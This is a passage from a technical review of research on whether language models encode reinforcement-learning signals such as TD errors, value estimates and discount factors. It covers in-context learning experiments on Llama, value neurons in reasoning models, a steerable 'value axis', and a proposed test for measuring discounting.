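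Every node had four neighbours, and the walk picked one at random, so even a model that knew the whole network could predict the next node only 25 per cent of the time. Llama averaged 24.3 per cent. Its features correlated with the successor representation at up to 0.62 and with a table of one-step transition probabilities at up to 0.49. The corresponding correlations for error signals were 0.60 for TD errors and 0.18 for surprise at the next word.

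Removing the best TD feature, in block 64, lowered Llama's accuracy to 18.9 per cent and made the three communities harder to tell apart in the next block. Features correlated with TD errors soon reappeared in later blocks, so Llama could apparently produce them in other ways. The researchers describe control lesions for the first two tasks but not for this one.

These results are strong evidence against a model that only counts one-step transitions, but weaker evidence for TD learning. A running count of which words tend to appear within several steps of each other would also resemble the successor representation, and would not need prediction errors.

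### Whether the features reveal a discount factor

Demircan and colleagues fixed the reference γ at 0.99 in all three tasks and report trying only one other value, 0, in the myopic comparisons. They did not aim to estimate a discount factor.

In the two-choice game, the first choice never earns an immediate reward, so a Q-learner with a γ of 0 has no preference at that point. Any positive γ would make it prefer the route with the better final reward. The gap of 135 therefore shows that later rewards affected Llama's first choice, but not how much it discounted them.

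The strength of that preference could in principle reveal γ. Suppose the best reward is 9 points after "apple" and 6 after "orange", and that β₁ and β₂ measure how sharply Llama favours the better option at the first and second choices. Once Llama has learned the values, its log-odds of picking "apple" are β₁ × γ × 3. At a second choice between rewards that also differ by 3 points, its log-odds of picking the larger are β₂ × 3. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, dividing the first log-odds by the second gives γ. If they can differ, the choices reveal only β₁γ and β₂, so γ remains unknown. For example, a β₁ of 0.4 with a γ of 0.99 predicts the same choices as a β₁ of 0.44 with a γ of 0.9, because both products are 0.396.

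There is no strong reason to expect Llama to be equally decisive at both stages. The second choice follows a line of text naming the current state, which may make Llama more decisive there. A learner also needs a good estimate of the second-stage rewards before it can value the first choice, and the delay in learning that value could look like discounting.

Even with equal sharpness, the choices would not give a precise estimate of γ. If β is 0.4, Llama should pick "apple" 76.6 per cent of the time with a γ of 0.99 and 74.6 per cent with a γ of 0.9. With 2,300 choices at each stage, the standard error of the estimated γ would be about 0.06, too large to distinguish 0.99 from 0.9 reliably. Both routes also take equally long to reach a reward, so changing γ does not change which route is better. The goal stated in the prompt was to earn as many points as possible within an episode, which involves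 no discounting.

The features do not identify the discount factor either, because reference signals at different discount factors are very similar in these tasks. The table shows how closely each signal at γ = 0.99 would match the same signal at other values of γ. These figures come from the structure of the tasks, not from Llama's activations.

| Signal | Correlation between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 | Correlation between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 |
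|---|---|---|
| TD errors in the two-choice game | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| State values in the five-by-five grid | 0.996 | 0.86 |
| Successor representation of the 15-node network | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The first row assumes that errors at the two stages vary equally around zero. The second uses fully learned values at distances of one to eight steps from the goal, and the third uses the fully learned table. When the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.999, a feature that correlates at 0.58 with the errors for a discount factor of 0.99 must correlate at between 0.54 and 0.62 with those for 0.9, so it could fit 0.9 better.

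The network task offers the best chance of ruling out very low discount factors, because the successor representation with a discount factor of 0.99 has a correlation of only 0.65 with the one-step transition table. Llama's features matched the successor representation better, which suggests a horizon of more than one step.

In the grid task, Llama was predicting the behavior of agents with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, so features that matched 0.99 perfectly might reflect the agents' discount factor and not Llama's own. Researchers could vary the agents' discount factor and see whether the best-fitting γ changed. They would need a different maze, since on this grid the shortest route is best at every positive γ.

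A probe trained on discounted labels can simply reproduce the γ the experimenter used to compute them. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because they are trained without such labels, but selecting their features by how well they match prediction errors computed with γ = 0.99 partly reintroduces it. A useful first step that needs little compute would be to reuse the recorded activations, recalculate the reference signals for many values of γ, and report the correlation at each value.

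### How a transformer could compute TD updates

Llama is a transformer, a network that processes its input in layers and uses an operation called attention to combine information from different positions. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer can do TD learning without changing its weights.

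Its input has one column for each past step. The column contains a list of numbers φ describing the state, the same kind of list for the next state multiplied by γ, and the reward. A last column describes the state to be evaluated. The network estimates a state's value as w·φ, a weighted sum of the numbers in φ, and each layer has the same effect as one update of the weights w:

w ← w + (α/n) × sum of [ (r + γw·φ′ − w·φ)φ ]

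The sum is over the n past steps, and the expression in round brackets is the TD error. The network never stores w as a separate list. The construction implies that the input row that initially holds the rewards contains the TD errors after each layer.

For example, suppose the record has two steps. The agent moves from A to B for no reward, then from B to the end for a reward of 1. Suppose also that γ is 0.9, that A and B have separate features, and that each layer corrects errors fully. The computation then goes as follows.

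| | TD error at A | TD error at B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

With each layer, the reward affects states one step further back. If every state had separate features, a reward more than three steps ahead would have no effect on the value estimates of a three-layer network of this kind, even at a γ of 0.99, so the network's horizon would depend on its depth as well as its discount factor.

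Wang and colleagues also trained such networks. They randomly generated thousands of small tasks and used ordinary TD learning to train a three-layer network to predict values, with every weight free to change. The final weights closely matched their construction, but only when the tasks varied enough. When the transitions or the state descriptions were always the same, the network did not learn the TD method. For a single layer, they proved that once training enters a certain family of solutions, it stays there, but they did not prove that training always reaches that family.

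In this construction, the discount factor γ is in the input, not the weights, and multiplies the description of the next state. The same network would compute values for a γ of 0.5 if the input used 0.5, so studying its weights alone would not reveal which discount factor it uses. Wang and colleagues also give a construction for average-reward learning, which has no discount factor.

An ordinary text prompt does not supply a discount factor γ. If Llama does something similar, it must get γ from its weights or infer it from the prompt. If it infers γ from the prompt, how heavily it discounts later rewards would depend on the task. The theory is little help in deciding between these possibilities, because the proof covers a simplified form of attention and a network that estimates values without choosing actions. Wang and colleagues also trained their networks on values, whereas Llama learned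 from text.

### Solving the task without values

Other procedures can learn from a record of rewards. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to choose the best action in new environments from a history of exploration. On five-by-five grids, the model often went straight to the reward after seeing it once, and it took shortcuts through places that were not in the history.

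A linear probe could decode state values from this network accurately, but it did better when the researchers defined value by straight-line distance to the goal rather than by the moves the agent could make. Further tests suggested that the network builds a map of the grid, computes the direction of the goal and moves that way. In branching mazes, the decoded values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, which is too short a range to guide the agent through the maze. In these mazes, the network seemed to mark the steps in its history that lay on the path from the entrance to the reward.

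This network is much smaller than Llama and was trained differently, so Llama may not work in the same way. The result is still relevant to the grid task, because the values an agent learns there depend only on distance to the goal. Demircan and colleagues did not test distance as a rival explanation. Distance alone would not explain the features that track TD errors, since those errors shrink as an agent learns, but it could explain some of the match with Q-values. A discount factor calculated from a distance signal would be unrelated to patience.

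### Other models and the role of rewards

The published study repeated most of its analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Both were worse than Llama at the two-choice game, and the Q-learner predicted their choices less well, but their features correlated similarly with values and TD errors. Results on the other two tasks were also similar. The researchers report no interventions on these models, so the evidence that the features affect behaviour comes only from Llama. Xu and colleagues have since reported neurons that encode TD errors in reasoning models, but they too chose the γ that defines the errors.

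Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, question whether language models make much use of the rewards in their prompts. They gave models their own earlier attempts at a task, each with its score, and then changed the scores. The tasks were two sets of programming problems and a text-based science game. With Qwen-3.5-9B, a record of past attempts improved performance on all three, and most of the improvement remained when the researchers flipped the scores so that the worst attempts had the highest scores. Replacing the scores with random ones or removing them made almost no difference to performance.

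They also measured how much more likely the model was to repeat an attempt when it appeared in the record. Including the worst program raised that program's average log-probability per token by 0.416. Adding a score changed this increase by at most 0.058, or 14 per cent. The increase was 0.360 with the true low score and 0.474 with a false high one, a gap equal to 27 per cent of the original 0.416. Position mattered more than the score, and moving the best program to the end of the record raised the share of exact repeats from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent.

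These findings may be compatible with those from Llama. A model already knows a lot about programming, so it can improve on an earlier attempt without a score, but it can learn whether "apple" is better than "orange" only from the points. Each programming task also consists of a single action, so discounting plays no part. Model size could matter too. The largest open model that Kwon and colleagues tested had 9 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama had failed to learn the two-choice game. They found the same weak effect of rewards in larger commercial models, but tested none known to exceed 100 billion parameters.

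*Reward Is Enough* (2025) concludes instead that language models do learn by reinforcement from their prompts. Part of its evidence is that some parts of Qwen3-32B's attention mechanism focus more on high-scoring pieces of creative writing, while others focus more on low-scoring ones. This is consistent with learning from both success and failure, but these parts might be responding to the quality of the writing rather than its score.

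Neither study looked for TD errors, so a useful next step would be to change the rewards while recording the features that Demircan and colleagues found. If the feature in block 34 represents a TD error, replacing an expected reward of 9 with 0 should lower its activity, even if Llama's next choice stays the same.

Researchers could then apply the method Masset and colleagues used on dopamine neurons. They could have Llama learn several cues from the prompt, each followed by the same reward after a different number of steps, and fit a curve to the feature's responses to the cues. Unlike an ordinary agent, Llama can learn new cues without further training, so any discounting in the curve would come from the model or the prompt.

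## Value signals in language models that solve problems step by step

A language model solves a maths problem by writing the solution one token at a time. In training, the only reward usually comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, the average return from any point is therefore the probability that the model will answer correctly. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses this identity, V(s) = P(correct | s), where the state s is the problem plus everything the model has written so far.

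Each token leads to exactly one next state, so the TD error for a token is the change in the chance of success. Suppose the chance is 40 per cent at the start, rises to 70 per cent when the model finds a useful substitution, falls to 20 per cent after a sign error and ends at 0 with a wrong answer. The TD errors are 0.3, −0.5 and −0.2, which add up to −0.4, the final reward (0) minus the initial value (0.4).

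### Training without a critic

Many training programs never estimate this chance partway through a solution. GRPO, a widely used method, has no critic. As *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) describes it, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight solutions are correct, every token in a correct solution gets 0.58 and every token in a wrong one gets −1.73. According to *GRPO-λ* (2025), one reason to drop the critic is that an accurate one is hard to train from a single binary reward at the end.

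A model trained this way may still carry value information. Training often penalises the model for moving away from the original model. For the best policy under such a penalty, with strength β,

β log [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)] = V(s′) − V(s)

where π is the trained model, π₀ is the original, and V is a value that takes the penalty into account. Token probabilities therefore contain the change in value at each step, but not its overall level. A model could in principle favour good tokens without estimating how well the whole solution is going. An estimate of the level would be useful for deciding when to abandon an approach, though, and a model that has only learned to predict text might also need one, because a solution that has gone wrong tends to continue differently from one that is going well.

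### Value neurons

Xu and colleagues looked for value estimates in models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Phi. They used TD learning to train a probe, a small network with 1,024 hidden units. They then tested whether the probe could predict a correct answer from the activations at the end of the problem, before the model had written anything. They measured this by AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen problem that the model solves than to one that it fails, and is 0.5 for guessing.

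They then ranked the coordinates (the individual numbers in the activations) by the total size of the weights connecting them to the probe's hidden units and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUC stayed about the same, and sometimes rose slightly, when only about 1 per cent of the coordinates were left. Xu and colleagues call the remaining coordinates value neurons. They found the same pattern on maths, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

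Reinforcement learning does not seem to have created the value neurons. Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two models that other teams had made from it by reinforcement learning. They counted the top 1 per cent of coordinates in each model as value neurons. Roughly 45 per cent of the original model's value neurons were also value neurons in each descendant, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. But this kind of training may leave much of a network unchanged, so coordinates that stand out for some other reason, such as unusually large activations, would probably overlap as well.

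To test whether the model uses these coordinates, the researchers set 1 per cent of one layer to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The unmodified model solved 75.2 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |

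In layer 2, they also removed several kinds of coordinate that earlier research had found unusual. Among these, removing the rogue dimensions lowered accuracy the most, by 9.4 points, whereas removing the value neurons lowered it by 38.2 points. Removing the value neurons also lowered accuracy on GSM8K (school-level word problems) from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent, and on ARC (school science questions) from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent.

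The model clearly depends on these coordinates, but perhaps not because they contain a value estimate. A model that had lost only its estimate of how well a solution was going should still solve many easy problems, so an accuracy of 1.2 per cent suggests much broader damage.

Xu and colleagues also made a comparison with factual recall, and conclude that value neurons are specifically tied to reward. But recall is a weak test for general damage because the answers are short. If the damage caused a fatal mistake in 0.5 per cent of tokens, a five-token answer would be free of fatal mistakes 98 per cent of the time, but a 300-token solution only 22 per cent of the time.

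The researchers name two possible confounds. The probe might pick different coordinates when trained on different samples of solutions, and the chosen coordinates might have large activations. Setting a large activation to zero changes the network's state more than zeroing a typical one, whatever the coordinate represents. Zeroing random coordinates with similarly large activations, or replacing each value neuron's activation with its average instead of zero, could control for this. Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for a preregistered independent replication that improved their understanding of the results.

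### Predicting success from the question

The value neurons were only moderately good at predicting success before the model began to write. Their AUC averaged 0.67 over four models and two sets of problems, compared with 0.62 for question length alone and 0.52 for the models' stated confidence. On the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length predicted success better than the value neurons on both MATH500 (0.77 against 0.71) and ARC (0.65 against 0.63).

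The average of 0.67 is probably somewhat too high, because Xu and colleagues used the pruning level that gave the best result in each case. Their MATH500 comparisons are also noisy, because each AUC is computed from about 100 held-out problems, a fifth of the set, and has a standard error of around 0.05.

Longer questions are often harder, so a probe can predict success by detecting length, even if the model doesn't estimate its own chances. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe predicted with an AUC of 0.881 whether a model's code would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. The researchers also tested activations after subtracting from each coordinate the part that prompt length could predict, a control that would also suit value neurons.

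A signal that predicts whether a model will answer one kind of question correctly may not work for another kind. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took a model's average activations on trivia questions it later answered correctly and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. They used the resulting direction to predict success on new questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC was 0.83 on trivia and 0.88 on naming the country a city belongs to, but 0.50, no better than chance, on GSM8K. The other five models scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on GSM8K.

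For comparison, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on a separate model's representation of the question text. The classifier did slightly better than the direction on trivia for five of the six models, but usually worse on other factual questions. This suggests that the direction contains information about what the model knows as well as about the question. Questions that models answered with "I don't know" tended to score low along the direction, so the direction may represent confidence.

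Xu and colleagues had more success with transfer between two sets of maths problems. A value probe trained on MATH500 predicted success on GSM8K with an AUC of 0.692, although predicting from question length gave 0.661. Transfer from trivia to maths is a harder test of whether a model has one general value estimate. The results from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that it may not have one, at least before it starts writing.

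The location of the value neurons is another reason for caution. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that early layers predicted success poorly and that prediction stopped improving around the middle of the network. Xu and colleagues' main results come from layers 2 to 5. A signal that early could depend more on features of the question, such as its length or topic, than on whether the model can solve it.

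Success also seems harder to predict in advance when the model reasons for longer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On maths problems, raising the effort from low to high increased accuracy from 86.6 to 92.0 per cent, but a linear probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The AUC of a baseline that used only the words in the question fell from 0.68 to 0.58. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the information was apparently present in a form that the linear probe could not extract.

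A proof in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) implies that even the best possible probe returns the average value of all the partial solutions that produce the same activations. That average equals the true value of a given partial solution only if the activations retain all the information in the text that is relevant to success.

### Errors partway through a solution

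Xu and colleagues also looked for "dopamine neurons", coordinates that track TD errors during a solution. They used their second probe, which they had trained on changes of more than 30 percentage points in the chance of success between paragraphs. Smaller changes would be hard to measure by having the model finish each solution several times. With ten completions per paragraph break, for example, the difference between two estimates near 50 per cent has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

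As with the value probe, performance held up when the researchers pruned most of the coordinates. But the mean rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors was weak, at 0.28 across all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, and it was lower at the other three thresholds they tried. One coordinate in layer 5 of a larger model peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake, but examples like this can't show how consistently the coordinate behaves.

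Using the dopamine probe to choose how a solution continued improved accuracy on MATH500. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidates, and the researchers kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent when they chose at random and 67.3 per cent with the next best method, which asked the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. The probe beat the best alternative for each model by 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 points, so only one model showed a clear advantage.

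The probe could guide the search even if the model itself doesn't use the information. The same is true of the value probe in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, which supplies the training program's baseline and needs at most two solutions per problem.

### Persisting or starting again

If a model uses a value estimate to decide whether to continue, raising the estimate should make it persist and lowering it should make it reconsider. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B. The prediction is more specific than predicting only that accuracy will fall.

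The researchers generated 300 conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each rewrite. In the first paragraph after the assistant had discovered the rule, they averaged the activations before and after the point where the text satisfied the rule. They subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average to get a direction they call the value axis.

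On problems from the AIME maths competition, activations along this axis were higher when the model said it thought its answer was correct. They dropped just before it wrote phrases such as "Wait" and changed course. Steering the model towards high value reduced this backtracking, and steering towards low value increased it. Steering also changed how often the model said "yes" when asked if its answer was correct. This effect reversed when the model was asked if its answer was incorrect, so the axis does more than make the model agree.

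Jiang and colleagues also found that training can change these values without any value-related objective. They trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The preferred word had the highest value in 36.2 per cent of tests after training, up from 21 per cent. However, raising the value of an option in the user's list did not make the model choose it more often. The axis seems to affect the model's confidence in what it is already doing, and there is less reason to think it determines which option the model chooses.

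The axis compares later tokens in a paragraph with earlier ones, so it might partly represent position. Position can't easily explain the reversal when the question is inverted, but it would matter in studies that use the axis to track how value changes over a long solution.

### Why there is no discount factor yet

None of these studies measured a discount factor. Xu and colleagues chose the γ in their TD training, so any discounting in their probe's output could reflect that choice. The other probes either predict success or contrast activations before and after it, and neither method estimates how much the model discounts.

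Language models may also not discount future rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1. A solution that is certain to succeed then has a value of 1 whether it needs another 100 tokens or 10,000.

Value could still appear to decline with the length of the remaining solution, because the model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer solution. A 0.01 per cent chance per token of ruining the solution would look like a discount factor γ of 0.9999, just as the risk of a game ending early would look like discounting.

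A preference for short solutions doesn't prove that a model discounts future rewards. The GRPO objective in *When Right Meets Wrong* divides each solution's contribution by its number of tokens. If two correct solutions have equal scores, each token in a 500-token solution gets ten times the weight of a token in a 5,000-token one. This might teach the model to prefer short solutions even with γ at 1.

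Training language models with discounting affects how they behave. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models trained by GRPO with a γ below 1 wrote shorter solutions and, on average, matched the accuracy of undiscounted models, though the researchers chose the discount setting partly because it matched accuracy in training. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model that switched approaches more often when the researchers lowered the discount factor for correct answers, quickly giving up on approaches that did not seem to lead to an answer immediately.

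### A proposed length test

A direct test would measure whether decoded value falls as the remaining solution gets longer while the chance of success stays the same. The following proposal for such a test uses invented figures.

Researchers would collect many partial solutions and have the model finish each one 100 times. They would record the share of correct completions, p, and the number of tokens that the correct completions needed, L. If L varies little for a given partial solution, its discounted value is about pγᴸ. A probe with an unknown scale a and offset b would then output

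v = b + aγᴸp

Among partial solutions with the same remaining length, plotting v against p gives a line with slope aγᴸ. The ratio of the slopes at two lengths doesn't depend on a or b. For example, if the slope is 0.80 with 200 tokens left and 0.60 with 2,000 left, then γ¹⁸⁰⁰ is 0.75, so γ is 0.99984 per token and the horizon is about 6,300 tokens. A separate signal for remaining length would move the lines up or down without changing their slopes.

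To keep their own γ from affecting the result, the researchers could again train the probe to predict undiscounted success at one fixed distance from the reward, for example using only partial solutions with about 500 tokens left. They could also use the value axis. In either case, they should compare partial solutions with the same number of tokens already written, so that position can't affect the result.

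The main difficulty is that success may be harder to predict when more of the solution remains, as Lugoloobi and colleagues' results suggest. A less informative signal would also have a shallower slope. The table shows how the two explanations differ if the slope falls by a quarter and the average chance of success is 50 per cent.

| Chance of success | Decoded value with 200 tokens left | With 2,000 left, if the model discounts | With 2,000 left, if the signal is less informative |
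|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 50 per cent | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 100 per cent | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Discounting moves values towards zero, while missing information moves them towards the average. A separate length signal could hide this difference by shifting every value in the column, so the researchers would also need models with known discount factors. They could train copies of one model with γ at 1 and at several lower settings, then check whether the test ranks the copies in order of γ.

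If it did not, the test might be flawed, or the copies might not encode a discounted value, since GRPO does not require one. Copies trained with a critic that shares the model's layers would be more likely to encode one, so they would make a better first trial.

The researchers could then test whether the estimate predicts what a model does. Suppose the model can choose between an approach that takes 200 tokens and works 70 per cent of the time and one that takes 2,000 tokens and works 80 per cent of the time. If γ is 1, it should choose the longer approach. If γ is 0.99984, the extra 1,800 tokens reduce the longer approach's relative value from 0.8 to 0.6, which is below the shorter approach's 0.7, so the model should choose the shorter one.
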